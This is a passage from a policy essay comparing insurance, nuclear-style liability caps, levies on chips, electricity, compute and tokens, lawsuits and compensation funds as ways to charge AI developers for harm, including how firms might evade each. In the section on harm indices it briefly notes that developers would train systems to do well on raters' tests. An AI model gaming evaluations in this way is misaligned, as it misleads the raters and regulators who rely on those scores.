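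But premiums reflect only what the insurer might have to pay. If the $1 billion developer has to carry $10 billion of cover, the premium for a 1% risk of a $100 billion harm would be about $100 million. That is ten times what the developer expected to pay without insurance, but only a tenth of the expected cost to other people. An insurer that sold cheap cover for a rare catastrophe could also collect premiums for years and then go bankrupt along with its customer, so regulators would have to make insurers hold enough capital.

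Compulsory insurance is also hard to combine with punitive damages, because several American states, including California and New York, generally don't let insurers pay them. Unless a new law changed that, premiums there would leave out the awards that are supposed to represent the catastrophic risk.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One reason for caution is that thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers cope much better with losses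 that happen independently, like house fires in different towns.

Some firms do insure AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers cover for AI agents that pass an audit, which is close to what Weil wants insurers to do. These products mainly suit businesses worried about mistakes by the AI tools they use or sell, and are far too small to cover a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 0.3% of a $100 billion harm. One person familiar with the policy said the $300 million figure was much too high.

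### The nuclear precedent

The United States dealt with a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers wouldn't sell enough cover for a serious accident, and companies wouldn't build plants without it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the industry could owe for an accident and required plant operators to buy insurance. Congress has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024.

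Today a US nuclear operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that, so the public bears the remaining risk. The largest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, for which insurers paid about $71 million.

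Weil reports that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see the act as a possible model for AI. A limit on liability gives insurers a risk they can price, and victims get a guaranteed pool of money even if the company responsible is small. The table applies the nuclear figures to the $1 billion developer, with its 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm, to show how this would affect its incentives. It ignores insurers' overheads.

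| Arrangement | What the developer expects to pay for its own risk | Most that victims could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Liability with $10 billion of compulsory insurance | About $110 million | About $11 billion |
| Nuclear-style scheme | About $7 million | About $16 billion |
| Charge on expected harm | $1 billion | Nothing from the charge, unless the state sets the money aside |

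Under the nuclear-style scheme, the developer pays $5 million for its insurance and has a 1% chance of owing $158 million to the pool. Compared with liability alone, victims could collect 16 times as much, but the developer has slightly less reason to be careful. A company that could pay the full $100 billion would expect to pay $1 billion under liability alone, so the scheme would remove more than 99% of its incentive to be careful.

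Weil objects that the act makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent harm. He thinks the bargain can work for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a plant safe, and he notes that nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas. Strict safety rules kept plants safe, as unlimited liability might have done, although he also believes the rules have almost entirely stifled the industry since the 1970s. He says nobody can yet write rules that would guarantee the safety of advanced AI, so developers should keep bearing as much of the risk as possible.

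The nuclear pool would also be hard to copy. To match the nuclear industry's second layer, ten AI developers would each have to contribute about $1.55 billion, more than the developer in the example is worth. A shared pool might encourage developers to watch one another's safety, since each would pay for the others' accidents, but they are also competitors who keep their methods secret.

He objects mainly to the limit on liability, and a government could keep the compulsory insurance without it. The limit makes little difference for a company worth less than the insurance it has to carry, because victims couldn't collect much more anyway. It matters most for the richest developers, which could pay more than the nuclear cap and, without a limit, would have a reason to prevent larger disasters. If the government limited their liability, it could charge them for the risk it took over. Using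 the nuclear figures, the charge for a 1% chance of $84 billion in uncovered harm would be $840 million, and officials would again have to estimate the probability.

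## What would each approach cost to run, and who could avoid it?

A government that has chosen the right levy rate or liability rule still has to apply it to companies and stop them from avoiding it. Mansur's rule for carbon accounts for both problems by multiplying the cost of checking one payer by the number of payers, then adding the damage done by those the charge doesn't reach.

### How many companies would pay

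AI's supply chain has the fewest companies at the chip stage. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Huawei sells mainly in China, so about four large companies would pay an American chip levy, compared with roughly 150 payers for a carbon charge at refineries.

However, a levy on chip designers' sales could miss nearly a fifth of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022, because Google designs many of its own chips instead of buying them from a rival. Google holds around a quarter of that compute, and about three quarters of its share comes from chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. A government could close this gap by charging the levy when chips leave the factory or enter the country, because Google pays other companies to make them.

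The chips also have few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A charge would be harder to collect from the owners of the remaining 29%. Four or five customers bring in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the other half comes from many smaller buyers. Epoch AI estimated these figures from company disclosures and analysts' reports.

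There are more data centres. Muller's study covered about 2,800 in the United States, close to the number of collection points Metcalf and Weisbach proposed for a national carbon tax. If complying cost each data centre about €34,100 a year, as the EU's carbon trading system cost the average Swedish firm, the total would be €95 million a year, well under 1% of the $25 billion of pollution damage that Muller attributes to them.

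After that, the number of possible payers grows quickly. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, but Faivre and Cen point out that almost every company that builds a product on someone else's model trains it further. A levy on "training" would therefore have a few payers or many thousands, depending on how the law defined the word. Deployers come next, including any business that puts a chatbot on its website, followed by users.

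The cost of running a liability system depends mainly on the number of claims and the cost of each one. The number of potential defendants hardly affects it, because liability doesn't require a list of payers and nobody files a return.

### What somebody already measures

Utilities already meter the electricity and water that a data centre uses, so a levy on either can start from existing bills. A data centre that generates its own power needs a separate meter, which costs little compared with the generator. Faivre and Cen add that companies of every size already file tax returns and employ or hire accountants, whereas many AI safety rules require specialist staff that a small company would have to find. The tax office can also check what a firm reports against its other records on that firm.

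Computing is harder to measure. When a company rents it, the cloud provider keeps billing records, and Irwin and colleagues report that the largest providers already collect data on how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training a model or running one. When a company uses its own chips, no outside supplier has records that could confirm its figures.

AI companies already count tokens because they bill by them, but customers can't check the count. Before answering, models often write long passages of reasoning that customers never see. A company can also split the same text into tokens in more than one valid way, or run a cheaper model than the one it reports. The count depends on the language too. If a sentence takes ten tokens in English and twenty in another language, speakers of that language pay twice the tax for the same sentence, unless the tax office sets a separate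 rate for each language.

Irwin and colleagues worry that a company will overcharge its customers while reporting fewer tokens to the government. A tax office that can see the invoices could catch this by comparing the two counts, because the company wants a high count on the bill and a low one on the tax return. Their proposal gives up much of this advantage by exempting tokens that businesses buy. Those are the tokens most often sold by the count, while consumers mostly pay a flat subscription.

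Irwin and colleagues would use cloud providers as independent checkers. This could work for a developer that rents its computing, but Google runs its models on its own chips in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues say the same duties would apply to a combined company, which would leave Google checking itself. They accept that the system would be expensive to set up, but argue that the cost would be small compared with the revenue governments stand to lose as AI replaces workers. A better comparison would be with other ways of raising the same money, such as a higher rate on an existing sales tax, which would need no new auditors.

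### Separating AI from other computing

Some harms can be taxed without separating AI from the rest of a data centre's work. A kilowatt-hour from a gas plant does the same damage whether it runs a chatbot or a payroll system, so taxing all data-centre electricity is simpler and more accurate than taxing only AI's share.

A levy meant to charge for the dangers of capable models does need to define which computing counts as AI. Muller attributes only about 15% of data centres' pollution damage to AI. If a levy applied only to AI work, operators would have a reason to describe their computing as part of the other 85%. Some cases are hard to classify even for an honest company. Faivre and Cen ask whether a search engine's electricity counts as AI-related if people's searches later become training data for a model. They expect some companies to relabel their work and others to split into separate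 firms so that only one owes the tax.

One possible solution is to tax all the computing in a firm's data centres if it advertises an AI product. That would discourage exaggerated claims, and officials wouldn't need to define AI. But a firm that advertised its accounting software as AI would owe tax on all that computing, while a laboratory developing a dangerous model without advertising it would owe nothing.

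The government could define which chips are subject to the charge, instead of which work. American export controls already rely on such a definition, restricting sales to China of chips that meet certain technical specifications. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted those too in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A levy that started at a certain level of performance would encourage the same kind of redesign, but one that rose steadily with a chip's capacity would leave designers no threshold to stay under.

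The charge also has to treat owners and renters alike. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that most leading developers don't own the chips they use. Suppose a 10% tax applies only to rented computing. A developer that rents $5 billion of computing a year owes $500 million, while a rival that does the same work on its own machines owes nothing. The tax would push the first developer to build its own data centres, which would shrink the revenue without reducing harm. Faivre and Cen propose an hourly charge that includes internal use, which removes this incentive but relies on companies' own records of how long their chips ran.

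### What lawsuits cost

The best-known figures on the cost of American lawsuits come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), a business lobby that campaigns to limit such suits. It estimated that the country's tort system, which deals with harm outside contracts, cost $443 billion in 2020. Claimants received 53 cents of each dollar, and the rest went to lawyers, insurers and other expenses. An earlier edition put the claimants' share at 57 cents, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *New Study Further Highlights Need for Reform*. By 2022 the total cost had risen to $529 billion, according to the Chamber's *Tort Costs in America* (2024).

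At 53 cents on the dollar, getting $10 million to victims costs about another $8.9 million. The Chamber's members are often sued, so it has an interest in making the system look wasteful. But its total includes routine cases such as car accidents. A claim that an AI model caused a break-in would need expert witnesses and probably a long argument over access to the developer's records, so less than 53 cents might reach the victim.

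This overhead is a loss to society, but it doesn't weaken the developer's reason to be careful, because the developer pays its own lawyers as well as any damages. If half of all harms lead to a claim, and the developer spends 20 cents on its defence for each dollar of damages, it expects to pay 60 cents for each dollar of harm, instead of 50 cents in damages alone. In Shavell's model that brings its expected payment closer to the true harm, though a tax could close the same gap with less legal work.

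A levy looks cheaper per dollar collected, but it applies to far more activity. To charge for misuse with a token tax, the government would have to count the tokens in every holiday plan and school essay to reach the few requests that help a criminal. Liability is expensive per case, but only harmful cases incur that expense. A levy also doesn't pay victims, and a fund that did would need staff to decide who had been hurt and by how much, which is part of what makes lawsuits expensive.

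### Would data centres move?

A company can also avoid a levy by computing somewhere else. Faivre and Cen expect data-centre taxes to encourage moves to other states or countries, but they don't measure this effect. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva of how taxes affect where inventors live. Unlike an inventor, a finished data centre can't move, so a levy mainly affects where companies build new ones. Virginia's electricity tax is only five months old, too new to show an effect on those decisions.

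In a data centre with 70,000 chips worth $30,000 each, the chips would cost $525 million a year if they lasted four years. Drawing 100 megawatts all year would add $114 million for power at 13 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Charge per kilowatt-hour | Cost per year | Share of chip and power costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 cents, Virginia's rate | $9.6 million | 1.5% |
| 10 cents, Muller's estimate of the damage | $87.6 million | 14% |

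Virginia's tax is too small to drive many projects out of the state by itself. If building elsewhere delayed the opening by a month, the chips would lose about $44 million worth of working life, which is more than four years of tax payments. A levy equal to Muller's estimate of the damage would give developers a much stronger reason to build elsewhere. So a tax may look hard to avoid only because its rate is low.

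States have also used tax breaks to attract data centres, and some breaks are worth more per kilowatt-hour than the charges. Virginia's sales tax exemption is worth about three times its electricity tax. A company that left Virginia would need to find another state with a similar exemption. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them, so such offers may become rarer.

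Whether relocation defeats the levy depends on the harm. If a water charge leads a company to move a data centre from a dry county to a wet one, the charge has worked as intended. The same is true if a charge for grid congestion leads it to move to a less crowded grid. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so moving reduces the harm only if the new site has cleaner power, and increases it if the power is dirtier.

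Training a model is probably easier to move than running one for customers, because no customer is waiting while it trains. A developer can train a model anywhere with enough power and chips. Models can also serve distant customers, since a signal crosses the Atlantic and returns in less than a tenth of a second, while a model may take several seconds to write its answer. Laws on where companies may store personal data, and uses such as live voice conversation, are likely to keep some of this work near the customer.

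Developers appear to use distant chips when they have a strong reason. Senator Tim Scott said in December 2026 that Chinese developers, who can't freely buy advanced American chips, were reported to be using them remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work on models (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI notes that renting computing outside China is generally legal for Chinese customers, subject to some restrictions. An outright ban gives developers a much stronger reason to do this than a tax of a few per cent would, but their remote use of chips shows that the technical obstacles are small.

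### A threatened tax on building abroad

On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He named no rate or start date and said he hadn't yet told his own officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). His stated aim was to keep China from getting the data centres, not to reduce pollution or any other external cost.

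If Congress ever passed such a tax alongside a domestic levy, it could work as a kind of border measure, because a company would no longer save money by moving abroad. But Trump didn't say whether it would cover data centres that American companies only rent, as Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) points out. A data centre planned for Queensland, for example, would belong to an Australian developer, Zerra DC, with the AI company Anthropic as its main tenant. If the tax covered only owners, American companies could avoid it by renting from foreign landlords. Foreign companies wouldn't owe it in either case.

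The threat could also increase pollution. Trump objected to Google's plan to spend $15 billion on three data centres and energy infrastructure in Finland, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear, wind and water power. If the computing moved to a part of the United States where gas plants supply the extra demand, each kilowatt-hour would do about 7.6 cents of climate damage at Muller's value for carbon. A border charge based on harm would depend on the damage done by the foreign power supply, so a Finnish data centre might pay very little.

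### What chip smuggling shows

A levy on chips has only a few payers, but it could fail if companies could easily hide the chips. The main evidence comes from export controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China. He added that Nvidia had built a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop" it.

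Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the combined computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, equals about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that about a quarter has been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion, but allows for anything between 10% and 80%.

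China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Press reports say that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. This gap shows that even the chips' designer can have trouble accounting for them after the sale. It doesn't prove that Megaspeed sent the rest to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he hadn't believed that it was doing so.

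Nvidia sold most of these smuggled chips openly before anybody diverted them, so a levy collected at the factory or at the first sale would already have been paid on them. But smuggling would threaten a levy that varies with the chips' destination. If the United States exempted exports, a dealer could buy chips tax-free for a foreign company and then bring them back. Smuggling would also threaten any hourly charge that relies on officials knowing who has the chips.

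Breaking a ban is also more profitable than evading a levy. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, a markup of $15,000 to $30,000 on a $30,000 chip. Avoiding a 10% levy on the same chip saves $3,000. If officials catch a quarter of offenders, a penalty of $12,000 per chip cancels the expected gain from evading the levy. Canceling the gain from breaking the ban takes at least $60,000, before counting the smugglers' other costs. If officials catch only one offender in ten, both penalties have to be two and a half times as large.

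Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where chips are after they are sold. The checks could be data centre inspections, company declarations, or signals that each chip must answer. The industry's trade association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking rules potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

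In the signalling method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 400 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can cause the same delay. A smuggler can also unplug the chip from the internet, though inspectors would then at least know which chip to look for.

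IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study, estimated that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the cost to be feasible but not trivial. It recommends a central system run by an independent body, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

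Even a perfect location system would support only part of a compute levy. A tax office could use it to see that a chip was in Ohio, but not how many hours the chip had run or whether it was training a model or predicting the weather. An hourly charge would also need a meter inside the chip or the data centre, while a one-off levy on the chip needs neither a location system nor a meter.

### Charging where the customer is

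A token tax would not depend on where the computing happens. A company would owe the same tax on a German customer whether its servers were in Frankfurt or Texas. Many governments outside the United States already have a way to collect such a tax, because they tax digital services and collect the money from the seller at checkout, as Faivre and Cen note. The seller needs to know the customer's country but nothing about the power plant or the chips.

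A carbon charge at the border would require much more information. Suppose Germany taxed data centres' electricity for its pollution and wanted to charge foreign AI services equally. It would have to find out how much electricity each AI answer used and which power plant supplied it, and only a foreign company would have those records. Customs officers face the same difficulty with foreign steel, but AI answers also don't pass through customs, so Germany would have to rely on the company's reports or charge a standard amount.

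A border charge based on company reports would also invite reshuffling. A company with data centres in both Finland and a coal-burning region could report that it serves its German customers from Finland and everyone else from the coal-powered site. Its German tax bill would fall while its total pollution stayed the same.

The token tax is harder to escape by moving data centres, but it ignores how moving them affects the environment. A company owes the same tax on an answer whether the data centre runs on wind or coal. For a government that wants to reduce pollution, this drawback would outweigh the benefit of simpler collection, at least if its own data centres couldn't easily leave. Tokens are a good tax base for a government that mainly wants revenue from AI services sold to its citizens.

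Companies can also avoid a token tax by downloading a published model and running it on their own machines, so no sale takes place. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem and suggest an international register of advanced chips, with hardware that can report how owners use them. That would bring back much of the tracking that a token tax was supposed to avoid. Small companies can stay below a revenue threshold, and a larger one might try to split up to do the same.

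Another obstacle is the threat of American retaliation. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together and cite the EU's privacy and AI laws as rules that survived American opposition. A tax takes money directly from American companies, so it may provoke a stronger reaction than those laws did.

### Foreign developers and published models

Liability gives a developer no reason to relocate its computing. If a developer moves its data centre from Virginia to Finland and its model then harms a patient in Philadelphia, the patient has the same claim as before. Pennsylvania courts can usually hear the case if the developer does business with people in the state.

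Collecting the money from a foreign developer is harder. An American court can seize a foreign company's American bank account or its payments from American customers, but it needs another country's help to reach assets abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce one another's judgments. He acknowledges that such a treaty may not be politically practical. A developer with large American sales would often pay anyway to keep access to the market. The threat is weakest for a foreign developer that sells nothing in the United States and gives its model away.

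Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make this last case common. If the criminal who attacked the dental practice used a model published by a company in China, the practice might identify the model and win a judgment but still collect nothing. If the criminal used a model that an anonymous volunteer had altered to remove its safeguards, the practice might have nobody to sue except the criminal. A compute levy wouldn't help either, since running a downloaded model for an afternoon uses very little computing.

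Publishing a model doesn't always protect its developer from liability. Weil thinks that if Meta published its Llama 4 model and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. Meta could pay for a good deal of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit might affect what it publishes. A smaller American developer would face the same threat, but it could lose no more than the company is worth.

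Weil gives a harder case to show where liability ends. In his example, Meta publishes its model, Chinese developers catch up as a result, and OpenAI rushes out an unsafe product in response. The victim could sue OpenAI but not Meta. The Chinese developers did nothing to the victim, and American officials couldn't tax them. Taxing Meta's training run wouldn't capture the harm, because Meta would owe the same whether it published the model or kept it private. Weil concludes that the government may need to regulate the publication of models directly.

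Weil sees two further gaps in liability. If a government takes over its country's AI developers, private lawsuits lose much of their force, since a state can often block claims against itself. And if a foreign state's hackers steal a model, the developer may be liable for harm it couldn't have prevented. Charging the developer for that harm wouldn't improve its precautions, so Weil would add security rules and direct help from the government.

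Domestic companies can limit their liability too, for example by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would reduce the advantage of doing this. Some developers might also refuse to sell in a country with strict liability, which would protect its residents from ordinary accidents but not from a catastrophe that starts elsewhere.

| Instrument | Payers | What officials must measure | Main ways out | Possible remedies |
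|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip levy | About four large designers for an American levy | Chips made or imported, and their capacity | In-house chips, redesigned chips, false export claims | Charge at the factory or border, charge by capacity, compare trade records |
| Electricity levy | About 2,800 American data centres | Kilowatt-hours, which utilities already meter | Building in another state or country | Common rates across states, charges that vary with local damage |
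| Compute levy | A few cloud firms for rented computing, many more for internal use | Hours or operations, often from the company's own records | Owning the chips, relabelling the work, computing abroad | Include internal use, apply one rate to all computing, meter the hardware |
| Token tax | Companies that sell access to models, above a revenue threshold | Tokens sold and the customer's country | Running published models privately, under-reporting, splitting the company | Audits of cloud records, standard charges, joint action by several countries |
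| Liability | Only companies that someone sues | The victim's loss and its cause, in each case | Foreign assets, anonymous altered models, subsidiaries with few assets | Treaties on judgments, compulsory insurance, rules on publishing models |

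## How can a levy and liability be combined?

The United States already has three funds that pair a charge on an industry with rules about who pays for the harm it does. They cover oil spills, vaccine injuries and black lung, a disease that miners get from breathing coal dust. Under Shavell's rule for combining a levy with liability, courts award full damages and the levy makes up for harm that never leads to a successful claim. The oil and black lung funds roughly follow this pattern, while the vaccine fund replaces most lawsuits.

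| | Oil spills | Vaccine injuries | Black lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 9 cents a barrel | 75 cents a dose | $1.10 a ton for underground coal, 55 cents for surface coal |
| Status | Expired at the end of 2025, though the fund remains | In force | Permanent since 2022 |
| Who should pay first | The spiller, usually up to a cap | The fund | The mine operator |
| When the other party pays | The fund pays at once and bills the spiller | The manufacturer, in rare lawsuits | The fund, if no operator can or will |

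The oil rate comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) and its expiry from the IRS (2026). The vaccine rate comes from the website PolicyRisk, and the coal rates from the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

### What the three funds reward

Congress rewrote the law on oil spills after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons off Alaska in 1989. Spillers owe the cost of the clean-up, damage to nature and lost earnings. The tax on oil gives companies no reason to be careful, since a million barrels owed $90,000 whether they travelled in a sturdy ship or a leaky one, but liability does. BP and its partners paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars, for the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service.

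The oil fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill, so it would have covered about 2% of that bill if the company responsible had had no money. The fund also weakens liability for costs above a company's cap, because a company that pays them can ask the fund for reimbursement. The fund has lasted through several lapses in the tax, and held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024. That year it earned $362 million in interest, more than it has spent in recent years.

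An AI levy could easily repeat a gap in the oil tax. In 2011 the tax authorities decided that oil from tar sands wasn't taxable "crude oil", but the fund the tax finances still pays to clean up spills of it. Similarly, a levy on rented computing could feed a fund that pays for harm from models running on their owners' chips, which the levy wouldn't apply to.

In the 1980s lawsuits drove some vaccine makers out of the market and led others to raise prices (KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026)). Congress sent claimants to a special court process in which they don't have to prove that anybody was careless. An official table lists 14 injuries, and claimants with a matching injury usually don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Since 1988 the programme has compensated 13,310 claims and dismissed 13,360, and a decision takes two to three years on average (HRSA's *Data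 & Statistics* (2026)).

The programme's running costs are higher than its lifetime record suggests. Over its life, it has paid claimants 89 cents of every dollar it spent on awards and lawyers. In fiscal 2025 the figure was 69 cents, or about 45 cents if administration is included, using the $314 million of total expenses that KFF reports. The Chamber of Commerce estimated 53 cents for ordinary American lawsuits.

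A manufacturer with a safer formula pays the same tax as its rivals. It also gains little in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 law bars claims over a vaccine's design, though people can still sue over a badly made batch. Congress could accept this arrangement partly because injuries are rare, at about two compensated claims per million doses, and regulators approve each vaccine before sale, neither of which is true of AI models yet.

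In the black lung programme, the tax is higher for underground coal but doesn't depend on how well a mine controls its dust. Mine operators' duty to pay benefits gives them a reason to control dust, if they expect to be solvent when miners fall ill years later. In fiscal 2025, operators paid 6,767 beneficiaries and the fund paid 8,939.

The Department of Labor let large operators insure themselves with little security, treating their size as evidence that they could pay. Three of them filed for bankruptcy from 2014 onwards, and the department estimated that about $865 million of their liabilities would pass to the fund. Two Democratic members of Congress, Scott and Adams (2023), argued that weak security rules let operators profit from breaking dust limits at the public's expense. A 2024 rule required security for 100% of expected liabilities. In July 2026 the department proposed repealing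 that requirement, according to WorkCompCentral's *DOL Moves to Repeal 100% Security Requirement for Coal Operators* (2026).

The fund has also run at a deficit almost since it began, even though Congress forgave $6.4 billion of its debt in 2008. Its revenue in 2025 was $281 million, more than the $185 million it spent on benefits (Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, 2026). The deficit comes from interest on old debt and from a tax base that shrinks as the country mines less coal while former miners still need care. An AI fund could face the same problem if developers learned to do more with less computing.

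### A levy refunded for safety work

The obvious way to make a compute levy reward precautions is to refund part of it to the developers who take them. Bottle deposits work similarly. The buyer pays a few cents extra and gets them back by returning the bottle, and the shop only has to count bottles.

In theory a refund could work very well. If a developer expects to pay only a share p of the harm it does, and the government refunds the share 1 − p of its spending on precautions, the developer bears the same share of the harm, y(e), and of the cost of preventing it, e:

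p × y(e) + p × e = p × (y(e) + e)

The developer then chooses the precautions that are best for society, because anything that lowers y(e) + e also lowers its bill. In the earlier example, where a quarter of harms led to a claim, a 75% refund would raise precautions from 2 per unit to the ideal 5. A levy of 8.25 per unit would then bring activity to the ideal level too. The developer gets 3.75 of that back as the refund, and the other 4.50 covers the harm that escapes claims.

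Shavell rules this out by assuming that officials can't observe precautions, and that assumption is hard to drop for AI because safety work can't be counted as easily as bottles. With a 75% refund, a company that relabels $10 million of ordinary engineering as safety work collects $7.5 million. Officials would have to judge whether each project made a model safer, which is harder than counting hours of computing.

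Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, proposes a 25% tax credit for AI security research and responsible development. A company would qualify only if it spent more than in the previous year and published its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Publication is a good condition, since anyone can check it and rivals can use the results. The spending rule sets a baseline, as carbon offset schemes do, and companies can manipulate it. A company that spends $100 million every year gets nothing, while one that alternates between $90 million and $110 million qualifies every second year. The eight qualifying areas also include data privacy and governance, where the law already requires companies to do a good deal of work.

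Another weakness of a credit against income tax is that it gives developers nothing until they owe that tax. Ramzanali complained that the leading developers owe none because they make no profit. A refund of a compute levy would reach them immediately.

A 25% credit would leave many worthwhile precautions undone. If a safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm, but only a quarter of harm leads to a claim, the credit cuts the cost to $1.5 million while the developer saves only $1.25 million in damages. The developer won't buy the safeguard unless the credit exceeds 37.5%. With a partial credit, the developer still pays something and so has no reason to buy a useless safeguard, but that protection disappears as the credit approaches 100%.

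A levy on computing may discourage safety work, because testing a model takes computing too. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models identical developers and finds that cheaper computing makes their systems safer only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that raising spending on both by the same proportion makes systems safer. In that case, a levy would make systems less safe. Exempting computing used for safety tests would fix this, but a company could then describe ordinary training runs as tests.

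### Credits and tax rates based on ratings

Officials could judge the finished system instead of the spending. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes an "AI Reliability Credit", modelled on tax credits for energy-efficient goods, for consumers who buy AI products with a safety certificate. It also proposes a research credit for developers and tax penalties for unsafe systems. The published version, *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel), adds a proposal to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

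A certifier would have to test each product, and the tax office would have to check the paperwork. Arbel expects some companies to claim ordinary work as safety work, and would rely on detailed documentation, industry benchmarks and the tax office's experience of judging research claims. A developer could submit a cautious version for the certificate and loosen its safeguards in a later update, so the certifier would have to retest after every significant change. Developers would also get no reward for exceeding the pass mark.

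A consumer credit also makes AI cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it. On a $20 subscription, a $4 credit for certified products creates the same price gap as a $4 levy on uncertified ones. But the levy discourages risky use, while the credit leaves the price of uncertified products unchanged and costs the treasury money. Taking back past tax benefits also differs from damages because the amount doesn't depend on the harm. A company that had received $20 million in benefits could lose $20 million whether its system did $1 million of harm or $1 billion.

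In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) proposes an income tax on each AI system that learns from experience, with the amount depending on its scores on several indices of harm rather than on a pass mark. One index might measure how much copyrighted material the developer trained the system on, and another how often the system makes things up. The indices are modeled on the ratings that investors use to judge companies on environmental and social grounds.

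An index of harm could track some kinds of damage much better than compute does, because it measures the system's behaviour. But developers would train their systems to do well on the raters' tests, and the raters might disagree with each other, as agencies that score companies' social records often do. Errors also differ in severity, since a false statement about a drug dose does more harm than one about a film. Because the tax is on income, a system that makes no profit would owe nothing, however bad its scores.

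Avi-Yonah would also treat each AI system as a legal person, housed in its own company. Owners who refused to set up such a company would be fully liable for everything the system did, so Avi-Yonah expects every owner to set one up, as asbestos companies did when they put their liabilities in separate firms. This arrangement would make the system easier to tax, but victims could collect only what its company owned. Unless the law also required insurance, most of the owners' incentive to be careful would have to come from the tax.

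### A fund for harms nobody can trace

A levy could also pay victims who know that AI harmed them but not which model was responsible. The nearest current proposal is probably Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, but Faivre and Cen describe it as supporting workers, infrastructure and environmental repair, not compensating individual losses.

A fund would not need to identify the developer responsible, but it would need to determine how much harm AI adds. In the earlier example, a model caused 60% of the break-ins at 50 dental practices, and a court would charge its developer for all of them or for none. If each practice lost $50,000, a fund could instead pay each one 60% of its loss. The total would be $1.5 million, which is the harm the model added.

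Someone would have to estimate that 60%, perhaps by comparing break-ins before and after capable models became available. Victims would have reason to blame AI for ordinary attacks, and some would spend less on security if they expected compensation. Paying only part of each loss limits both problems.

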